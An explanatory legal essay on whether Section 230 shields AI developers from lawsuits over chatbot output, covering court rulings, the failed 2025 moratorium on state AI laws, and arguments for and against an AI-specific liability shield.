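# Section 230 as a Precedent for Federal Preemption and Liability Shields for AI

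## What Section 230 protects, which state laws it overrides, and whether it covers AI output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a U.S. federal law that protects online services from lawsuits over what other people post on them. If a Facebook user defames someone, the victim can sue the user but usually not Facebook. This makes Section 230 a liability shield, a rule that stops or limits lawsuits against a class of defendants. It also overrides any state law that conflicts with this protection, which is called preemption.

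Both effects matter in the American debate over how to govern AI. States have passed AI laws, and people who blame chatbots for their injuries have begun to sue the companies that build them. Some politicians and companies want federal law to stop the state laws, the lawsuits or both, and they cite Section 230 as proof that a light federal rule lets an industry grow. Their opponents call it a mistake to avoid repeating. Both arguments depend on what the 1996 law does and whether it already covers AI.

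### The problem Congress faced

Before 1996, courts judged online services by rules made for print. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is responsible for everything it prints, including readers' letters. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know what was in it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, an early online service that did not review what appeared in its forums, as a distributor and ruled in its favor.

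Four years later a New York state court reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of fraud in a stock offering. Prodigy sold itself as a family service. It issued content guidelines, ran software that screened for offensive words, and appointed board leaders who could delete posts. The judge reasoned that this control made Prodigy a publisher, potentially liable even for posts that none of its staff had read. (The brokerage's founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the anonymous user may have had a point.)

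After the two cases, the safest course for a cautious company was to moderate nothing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote in August 2026 that such decisions had created "a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content" (*People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, on FindLaw). Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote the amendment that became Section 230 to remove that incentive.

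### The statute, clause by clause

The main protection, in subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." This reverses *Stratton Oakmont*, so a service like Prodigy can screen posts without being treated as the publisher of the ones it misses.

Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from liability for removing material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable," provided it acts voluntarily and in good faith. According to a Congressional Research Service overview posted by the Federation of American Scientists, (c)(2) is more limited than (c)(1), because courts have read (c)(1) to cover decisions to remove material as well as decisions to carry it.

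Section 230's protection therefore depends on who counts as "another" information content provider. Subsection (f)(3) defines the term as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information." Because of the words "in part," a single post can have two providers, and a website that helps create the unlawful part of a post loses its protection for that post.

Under subsection (e), Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law or, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims. Because of the intellectual property exception, AI companies cannot use Section 230 as a defense against copyright suits over training data.

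In the official text on GovInfo, Section 230(e)(3) lets states enforce any state law that is consistent with Section 230. It also provides that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under a state or local law "that is inconsistent with this section."

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. Congress can say in a statute that it overrides state law (express preemption), or courts can infer it, for instance where a company could not obey both laws (implied preemption). Congress also decides how much state law to override. Floor preemption removes weaker state rules but leaves more protective ones in force, and a savings clause lists the state laws that survive. Paragraph (e)(3) is express preemption, and its first sentence works as a very general savings clause.

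The paragraph applies to both lawsuits and statutes. Most suits for harm are tort claims, such as negligence or defamation, which rest on state law made by judges. A negligence suit that would hold a website responsible for a user's post fails because it is a "cause of action" under inconsistent state law. A state statute can fail for the same reason. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (August 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently blocked AB 2655, a California law that required large platforms to remove deceptive content about election candidates, ruling that Section 230 preempts it. According to Courthouse News, the judge relied on preemption alone and did not reach the free-speech arguments, and the ruling protects only X Corp. and Rumble, the platforms that had sued. Platforms cannot always get such a ruling before a state enforces its law. FindLaw reports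 that in December 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota held that X lacked standing to use Section 230 against that state's election deepfake law before anyone had enforced it.

Section 230 is both a liability shield and a preemption clause, and it preempts state law exactly as far as the shield extends. In 1996, Congress barred states from holding one party responsible, as publisher, for another party's words, but did not bar them from regulating the internet in general.

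### How courts widened the protection and then narrowed it

Courts generally apply a three-part test, under which Section 230 bars a claim if the defendant is a provider or user of an interactive computer service, the claim would treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information at issue came from another information content provider. For the second part, the Ninth Circuit looks at the legal duty behind the claim. If the defendant could meet that duty only by monitoring what third parties post, the claim fails.

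The Fourth Circuit gave the most important early reading of Section 230 in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Shortly after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, an unknown person posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the attack and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received many abusive calls and death threats. He complained to AOL, which removed the first post, but more appeared. Zeran argued that even if AOL was not a publisher, it was a distributor that had been notified of the posts, so the old bookshop rule made it liable for acting too slowly. The court held that distributor liability is one kind of publisher liability, so (c)(1) bars both. It also warned that if services became liable once notified, they would delete whatever anyone complained about.

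After *Zeran*, a service could ignore a complaint and keep its protection. That goes well beyond undoing *Stratton Oakmont*, and Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that the text does not require it. The breadth that critics and admirers of Section 230 have in mind owes as much to *Zeran* as to the statute's text.

Congress narrowed the protection in 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which added the exception for federal civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. Courts have narrowed it more than Congress has. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" from videos that strangers had made and TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, and therefore not information provided by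 someone else. Other courts still treat recommending content as an ordinary part of publishing.

Plaintiffs have also learned to challenge a product's design rather than its content. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) describes an April ruling that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims over Instagram's allegedly addictive features, because the alleged harm comes from the platform's design, not the information on it. *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that many courts are not taking that position.

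The latest ruling to narrow Section 230 concerns when a defendant can appeal. A federal court in California is handling thousands of suits together that allege Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior in adolescents. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims but let others proceed, and Meta appealed immediately. A party must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing, but courts make an exception for defendants with immunity from suit, because the right to avoid a trial is lost once the trial has happened. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal, holding that Section 230 provides "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit." The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

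The distinction matters because American lawsuits become expensive well before they are decided. If a judge denies a motion to dismiss, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and make witnesses available. Each side usually pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, considers early dismissal of bad cases the whole point of Section 230. Cope (2026) expects longer and costlier litigation for services large and small in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The privacy group EPIC, which filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, describes the ruling as a blow to the tech giants in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

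Masnick overstates the loss somewhat. A trial judge can still dismiss a case at the outset under Section 230, and often will. If the judge refuses, the defendant no longer has an automatic right to appeal before discovery begins. It can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, as Meta did over an earlier ruling in the same litigation, though the judge refused. This is a nuisance for a company with Meta's budget, but it may determine whether a small forum facing one stubborn plaintiff settles.

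The Ninth Circuit's opinion also pointed to statutes in which Congress expressly granted immunity from suit. One of them, an antitrust exemption, spares defendants "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial." If Congress copied Section 230's wording for AI, it would provide weaker protection than those statutes do.

### Is AI output information "provided by another"?

Section 230 does not mention artificial intelligence, so whether it covers AI output depends on (c)(1) and (f)(3). A company that offers a chatbot over the internet probably satisfies the first part of the test, since it runs an interactive computer service. The third part is harder because it depends on who provided the text that the chatbot writes.

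The textual argument against coverage is that a developer that trains and runs a model is responsible, at least "in part," for creating what the model writes, which makes the developer an information content provider. Brown sets out this argument in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, an article for *Reason* magazine, and reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, agrees. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar observation in February 2023 at the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting other people's content, and he assumed for the sake of his question that such output is not protected. Neither man's view binds a court. Cox's later view of the statute is not law, and Gorsuch was testing a lawyer's argument in a case the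 Court decided without interpreting Section 230.

Three arguments support applying Section 230 to AI output. One is that a chatbot produces nothing until a user asks, so the user is the true source of the result. This is persuasive when a user dictates a sentence and asks the model to repeat it, but much weaker when someone asks an innocent question and gets a libelous answer.

Another argument relies on the training data. A model learns from text that third parties wrote, so on this view its output only recombines their information. *Defamation by Chatbot*, an article in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, responds that this argument should fail whenever the plaintiff can show that the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. The article also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, build sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and that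 this has never excused defamation.

The last argument has the best support in case law. Courts have long protected "neutral tools," meaning features that treat lawful and unlawful content alike. Explaining why Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to rule out Section 230 protection for AI, data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts tend to extend Section 230 as far as they can, and that some have excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral." Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* builds an argument on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described recommendation algorithms as passive and agnostic about content. The analogy is strained because *Taamneh* concerned aiding and abetting under an anti-terrorism statute, not Section 230, and its algorithms passed along videos and posts that users had already made, whereas a language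 model writes the content itself.

The strength of a Section 230 defense will probably depend on the output. A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word is doing roughly what a search engine does, and a court could well protect it. An answer that combines several pages and adds a false connection between them is harder to defend.

### What the courts have done so far

The best-known AI cases offer little guidance on Section 230 because the defendants have not relied on it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. The summary falsely said the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) recounts. OpenAI did not raise Section 230. According to its lawyers at Gibson Dunn, it argued that Walters could prove neither fault nor damages,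 and that it takes great effort to warn users about false output. The Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025 on those grounds, and also because no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the summary as fact.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* began with the suicide of a fourteen-year-old Florida boy who had become intensely attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued for negligence and defective design. The company moved to dismiss on First Amendment grounds and did not raise Section 230. In May 2025 the federal judge declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and let most of the claims go forward.

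The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made about him, including invented accusations of rape and a fictitious criminal record. According to the judge's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026), Google sought dismissal by arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to a third party, or actual malice (knowledge that a statement is false, or reckless disregard of whether it is). Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and the opinion does not mention Section 230. The Delaware judge rejected all three arguments in July 2026 and let the case proceed to discovery.

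Three well-advised companies did not use the well-known Section 230 defense. A plausible guess is that they had other ways to win, and that a ruling against them on Section 230 would have hurt them in every later case.

A court has now addressed the point. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who lost money in a stock scam advertised on Facebook alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had used generative AI to write some of the ads' false text. Meta raised Section 230 as a defense, but in March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court for northern California, refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He acknowledged that the scammers' instructions had prompted the wording but said it was "still the creation of Meta."

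On the same day, however, Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim in a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread scam advertisements. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, law professor Eric Goldman (2026) suggests that *Bouck* may mean that Section 230 doesn't cover new material from a model but still covers verbatim repetition of a user's or a third party's text.

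*Bouck* is a trial court's ruling on unproven allegations, and it does not bind other judges. Although Meta had lost its Section 230 defense, Seeborg dismissed the investors' case in June under a federal statute that bars state-law suits over false statements in securities sales. The statute applied because the investors had argued that the false statements were Meta's own.

More tests of Section 230 are coming. Three Tennessee teenagers have sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies the suit as a possible test of the law. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October 2026, and many of their claims resemble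 those the states had recently settled with Meta.

### One chatbot, three legal problems

Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Three different legal consequences might follow, and Section 230 treats them differently.

(a) *The injured user sues the developer for negligence and defective design.* Section 230 probably does not stop this suit. The advice came from the developer's own model, so the third part of the test fails. The result would be different if a human had written the advice and the developer had only hosted it. In *Doe v. Snap, Inc* (2025), the Delaware Superior Court, which later heard Starbuck's case, dismissed claims against Snap, Verizon and Apple over material that a user had created. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* reports that the court did so even where the plaintiff had labeled the claims negligence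 or design defect. The injured user would still have to prove that the developer was careless or the product defective, and that the advice caused the injury. In a pending case described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

(b) *A state statute requires developers to test their models and report incidents.* Section 230 leaves this statute in force. A developer can test its model and file a report without monitoring or removing third-party content, so the duty is consistent with Section 230 and the first sentence of (e)(3) protects it. California's AB 2655 failed because it required platforms to take down other people's content, and a state AI law would fail for the same reason only if it imposed a similar requirement.

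(c) *A swindler uses the chatbot to sell a fake cure, and a victim sues the developer.* This is the closest case of the three. If the swindler wrote the sales pitch and used the chatbot only to send it, the words are the swindler's, and Section 230 gives the developer a strong defense. In a similar ruling, a federal judge found that Section 230 barred claims against Google over scam apps in its store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. If the model composed the false claims about the cure, *Bouck* weighs against that defense. Even then, the victim would need to show that the developer owed a duty to a stranger or knowingly helped the fraud. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI is arguing on similar grounds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI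 Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

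## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and the argument from precedent

Section 230 does not stop states from requiring AI developers to test their models and report incidents, and by the spring of 2025 many states were considering such laws. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of the year, the vast majority of them in the states. Kevin Frazier is a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, and Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Both favored the moratorium that House Republicans proposed that May, which would bar states from enforcing their AI laws for a set period.

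### What the House passed

The moratorium was subsection (c) of Section 43201 of H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. The rest of the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with AI. According to the copy in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), the moratorium barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation" "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce."

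The text then listed exceptions. States could enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to promote AI, such as by speeding up permits. They could also charge reasonable fees and enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. Under the most important exception, a state law survived if it placed no "substantive" requirement on AI systems. The text's examples of such requirements included design and documentation rules, taxes, and "civil liability." A state law could impose such a requirement only if federal law did too, or if the requirement came from a "generally applicable law" that treated non-AI systems with "comparable functions" the same way. Ordinary fraud law is the standard example of a generally applicable law.

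The definitions were very broad. An "automated decision system" included any computational process derived from "data analytics" that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. Both a credit score and a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants fit that description. David Brody, a civil rights lawyer, concluded in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* (2025) that the term meant "any meaningful use of a computer." He also noticed that the drafters had joined the main exceptions with "and" where they presumably meant "or." Read literally, the exceptions protected a state law only if it promoted AI and also met the other conditions, which almost no law could do. He was right about the grammar, though most judges would have tried hard to find a reading that gave the exceptions some effect.

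### From 215–214 to 99–1

The House passed H.R. 1 on May 22, 2025, by 215 to 214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the drafters added the exception for criminal penalties shortly before the vote.

The moratorium faced a further obstacle in the Senate, the Byrd rule. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The Byrd rule keeps provisions out of reconciliation bills if they have no effect on the federal budget or only an incidental one, so a bare ban on state laws was clearly vulnerable. On June 5, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, released a version that tied the ban to federal money by denying states that enforced their AI laws access to a $42 billion program for extending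 broadband. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025) notes that the Senate text also dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

Cruz later revised the text again. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the new version put only a $500 million AI infrastructure fund at risk. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025), committee Democrats argued that the wording still made the full $42 billion conditional.

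The most important Republican critic was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act to protect performers against AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and let states still regulate some subjects, including child safety and people's rights to their voice and likeness. The deal collapsed within two days. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, to offer an amendment removing the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* identifies Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted no.

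The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, since Cruz voted to remove his own provision, but it was real and came from both parties. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and objected to putting the broadband grants at risk.

Supporters tried again in November, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper from the think tank Center for American Progress, dates the first reports of the plan to November 17. A week later, Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Federalism* that nobody had published the proposed text. Congress passed the defense bill without the proposal, and in December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws instead.

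### Would the ban have stopped lawsuits?

The moratorium would most clearly have blocked state laws written for AI. Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, judged that it would probably block an Illinois law on AI in hiring and a Utah law on disclosing chatbots. He thought it might also block a Texas privacy law, because that law lets consumers opt out of automated profiling, though it is not specifically about AI.

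The dispute over tort claims was much sharper. Committee Democrats argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that the moratorium would block them all, even wrongful-death suits. They wrote that the Supreme Court had made clear that a tort suit "regulates" its defendant, but they cited no case. They also argued that the drafters must have meant the moratorium to cover "civil liability", because the exceptions listed it among the requirements a state could not impose. In their view, the exception for generally applicable laws would not save any tort claims, because AI usually replaces a person, which leaves no "comparable" non-AI system to treat in the same manner.

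The moratorium restrained only states, so this argument needs a premise that connects it to a lawsuit brought by a grieving parent. Brody supplied one, which is that a state court enforces state law when it orders a company to pay damages. The Supreme Court took that view of a private libel suit in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

Frazier and Thierer interpreted the same words in nearly the opposite way. They thought "court-based common law remedies" would have continued as before, because negligence and product liability law apply to everyone. They added that when a statute is ambiguous, courts presume Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. They acknowledged that lawyers debate whether this presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law.

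Two Supreme Court cases on similar wording help decide between these readings. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) arose from a 1995 boating accident that killed Jeanne Sprietsma. Her husband sued the maker of the outboard motor, which had no propeller guard. The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 preempted any state "law or regulation" not identical to a federal regulation, but the justices unanimously let the suit proceed. They reasoned that "law," when it stands beside "regulation," means rules that a legislature or agency has enacted. If "law" also covered judge-made law, it would be broad enough to cover regulations, and the word "regulation" would be redundant.

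The moratorium used the same pair of words, which supports R Street's reading, but the boat safety act also had a savings clause. *No state action for lack of propeller guard*, a note on the Illinois decision that the Supreme Court reversed, quotes the clause as saying that complying with federal rules does not relieve anyone "from liability at common law." The House moratorium had no provision that explicit.

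The other case supports the Democrats. A federal statute on medical devices bars states from imposing on a device any "requirement" that differs from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that his negligence and strict-liability claims imposed such "requirements," so the statute preempted them. The patient's side also relied on an FDA rule that exempted state requirements "of general applicability" from preemption. The Court rejected this argument because the suit still depended on applying general duties to a particular catheter.

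The moratorium used the key terms from both *Sprietsma* and *Riegel*, but "law or regulation" appeared in the ban, while "requirement," with "civil liability" as one example, appeared only in the exceptions. An exception cannot forbid something the ban never reached, so under *Sprietsma* a tort claim would have survived without needing an exception. On that reading, "civil liability" refers to statutes that create it, as Utah's chatbot law does. Even if a court had read the ban more broadly, *Riegel* would not have settled the matter, because this time Congress itself would have written the exception for generally applicable laws, and that exception would have expressly covered "requirements." A chatbot that gives medical advice also has a fairly obvious non-AI counterpart in symptom-checking programs that follow fixed rules.

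So most tort claims would probably have survived. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, by Cantwell's own staff, also suggests that the ban would not have given total immunity. It lists many statutes that the ban would suspend, but says the ban was unlikely to preempt state privacy laws "in their entirety."

That uncertainty would have been expensive to litigate, though. The Institute for Law & AI's commentary on the Senate text concluded that companies could likely enforce the moratorium in court themselves. Any competent defense lawyer would have tried. Brody expected at least five to ten years of lawsuits over the moratorium's scope.

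The five-year compromise would have made things worse for plaintiffs in one respect. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* quotes the compromise's revised exception, which covered "a body of common law" that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." Including common law in the exception implied that the ban reached judge-made law, and saved it only if it passed a test that no court had applied to such a statute. Cantwell called the result "Section 230 on steroids." Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, thought the new wording merely clarified what was already true. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, expected common law to pass the test because it is general by nature. They thought the real danger was to the laws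 Blackburn had set out to protect, such as the ELVIS Act, which falls almost entirely on AI companies.

Preserving tort law also helps victims less if tort law fits AI badly. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* accuses the industry of arguing both sides. AI companies tell legislatures that existing law already covers the harm, while chatbot developers argue in court that their products are services outside product liability law and that they owe no duty of care to users who come to them for therapy. Both positions can be legally correct at once, which would leave an injured person with no remedy unless a state passed a new statute, and the moratorium would have suspended that statute.

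### The moratorium beside Section 230

Section 230(e)(3) provides that no one may bring a "cause of action" under inconsistent state law. The moratorium's drafters could have used that phrase to stop lawsuits, but did not. They could also have borrowed from the airline statute, which preempts any state law, regulation "or other provision having the force and effect of law" on certain subjects. The Supreme Court applied those words to a judge-made contract claim in *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014).

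The two measures have nearly opposite scopes. Section 230 covers every form of state law, including lawsuits, but only where the law would hold a service liable for someone else's content. The moratorium would have covered nearly any subject, but its clear targets were statutes and regulations that single out AI.

This changes the results for the chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The injured user's negligence suit against the developer probably goes ahead under either law, though with a longer preliminary fight under the moratorium. Section 230 leaves the state statute on testing and incident reports in force, but the moratorium blocks it. Under the House text, a state might have kept the statute enforceable by attaching a criminal penalty, but the Senate text removed that option. If a swindler uses the chatbot to sell a fake cure, Section 230 helps the developer if the swindler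 wrote the pitch. Under the moratorium, it doesn't matter who wrote the pitch, so the victim's suit against the developer has the same result as the injured user's. The state could still apply its ordinary fraud laws to the swindler.

### Did federal restraint build the internet industry?

In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) supported the moratorium by arguing that American internet companies came to lead the world because Congress chose a light federal approach in the 1990s and did not allow "50 different state Computer Control Commissions" to hold them back. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he named the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 among the laws responsible. Section 230 was part of the Telecommunications Act, but it was not his model for the moratorium. The R Street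 Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* reports that he suggested the idea in a 2024 paper, drawing on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, and did not write the bill's language. In his comments to Congress, he also cited a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight as a model.

As evidence of success, Thierer cites government figures showing that in 2022 the digital economy added $2.6 trillion in value, about 10 percent of GDP, and supported 8.9 million jobs. These figures measure the industry's size but cannot show why it grew. American companies also had a huge home market, plentiful venture capital and a head start in chips and software. To isolate the effect of any one law, a study would have to compare similar companies or places with and without it.

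Thierer compares the United States with Europe, where he says heavy regulation devastated the digital economy. The comparison is an awkward test of the liability part of his argument, because the European Union also gave hosting services a liability shield in 2000, on condition that they remove unlawful material once they know of it. If liability law explains the gap between the American and European industries, that condition must be the reason.

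American internet companies flourished under light federal rules and a fair number of state ones. A 2002 California law required businesses to disclose data breaches, and a 2003 law required websites to post privacy policies, both before Facebook started in 2004. This history doesn't prove that 1,000 AI bills would be harmless, and Thierer's worry about small companies facing dozens of conflicting definitions of "high-risk" AI is reasonable.

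### How far earlier preemption went

The Internet Tax Freedom Act stopped states and cities from taxing internet access and from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce, but left them free to regulate internet companies in every other way. The 2004 spaceflight law is a weaker precedent because it restrained federal regulators, not the states.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues that the moratorium was unprecedented in scope. He concedes that Congress has sometimes preempted state rules to leave a matter unregulated. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 cut back federal control of air fares and barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services." But it left in place state law on lost luggage, airport zoning and much else, and by 1978 federal and state governments had decades of experience with airplanes. He writes that a ban on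 all state laws regulating airplanes would have been "totally out of the question."

He uses electricity to show how the division of regulatory authority usually develops. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, and cities regulated it first. States began to take over in 1907. After courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress passed the Federal Power Act of 1935, which put interstate transmission and wholesale sales under federal control and left retail sales to the states. Nobody in 1890 could have drawn that line, because electricity could not yet travel far enough to make interstate sales an issue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found, in a study of earlier preemption fights, that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement.

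Frazier and Thierer reply that Congress preempted state law in the 1990s without substituting a new regime. They are right about internet taxes, but the Telecommunications Act is a poor example, since it barred states from keeping companies out of the telephone business while setting detailed federal terms on which rivals could enter. Bullock therefore has the stronger argument on scope, and none of the statutes his opponents cite is nearly as broad as a moratorium on "any law or regulation" of a whole technology.

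He would prefer that Congress preempt narrow categories of state law as it writes federal rules to replace them. The weakness of this approach is that it could take too long. About half a century passed between the first homes getting electricity and the Federal Power Act, and a Congress that struggles to pass anything may never pass a second round of legislation. Still, if AI changes faster than electricity did, a division of authority fixed for ten years would also go out of date faster.

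### Whether a mistake can be corrected

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws the opposite lesson from the 1990s. In *A New Section 230*, Carson (2025) calls preemption "version 2.0" of the 1996 law. He developed the point before the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026. *Learning From Section 230* describes the law as a "meta-law," one that settles who will govern an industry but not how. Carson describes the result as "frozen in place." In his account, courts dismissed cases too early to work out what platforms owe the people they harm, state laws were preempted before anyone could test them, and Congress lacked the votes to change course.

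The label fits the moratorium better than it fits Section 230. The 1996 law contains a rule of conduct, though a permissive one, for services that carry or remove other people's posts. The moratorium set no rules for AI companies and only limited which governments could set them. Carson also assumes that preemption would stop states from applying tort law. That was probably wrong under the House text, and his comparison is much weaker if injured people can still sue.

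"Frozen" is also too strong. Congress amended Section 230 in 2018, and courts have since narrowed it further and are now developing the judge-made law that Carson says never developed. The most recent narrowing came in August 2026, five months after Carson testified.

However, it is developing very late. Congress has narrowed the statute once in thirty years, and people whose suits failed in the meantime get nothing from the new rulings. Judges could also decide that a claim about Instagram's design was not really about publishing. The moratorium would not have left them similar discretion over a state law on testing AI models, because such a law is unmistakably about AI.

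The moratorium might have been extended past its expiration date, which supporters could cite in its defense. Congress has extended temporary measures in the laws they used as models. It enacted the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1998 as a three-year measure, extended it repeatedly, and made it permanent in 2016. The spaceflight law's restriction on safety rules was due to end in 2012 and now runs until 2028.

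## Proposals to give AI developers a liability shield, or to deny them one

The 2025 moratorium targeted state statutes, and most lawsuits over injuries from AI would probably have survived it. Other proposals address these lawsuits directly. Some would protect AI developers from claims that Section 230 probably does not block. Others would prevent courts from extending Section 230 to AI developers or would give injured people new grounds to sue. None has become law.

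### The case for a shield made for AI

In 2023 Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT because it works much like a search engine. She has since concluded that the law does not cover chatbots, because they express their developers' own editorial choices. In *Reason*'s *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, she predicts that "we'll eventually need a new kind of immunity" for text that a user and a model produce together. The same article quotes Eric Goldman's essay "Generative AI Is Doomed," which suggests that the law could treat the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators," a status without clear precedent.

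The practical worry is that developers cannot predict everything their models will write. In the R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, Adam Thierer and Shoshana Weissmann gave the example of a user who asks a chatbot for a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza and is told that Danza hates puppies. Only the user meant any harm, but the developer would be liable too. Thierer and Weissmann wrote that because people will always find ways around a developer's rules, "AI companies could not operate at all." Axios' *First look* mentions a milder worry, that developers would make their products too cautious to be useful.

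Ordinary law is more forgiving than this example suggests. In a negligence case, a company pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $1 million filter would prevent an error that would do $20 million of damage. If the chance of that error is 1 percent, the expected loss is $200,000, and leaving the filter out is not negligent. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is $2 million, and leaving it out is negligent. When nobody could have foreseen an output, the developer had no reason to think P was more than tiny.

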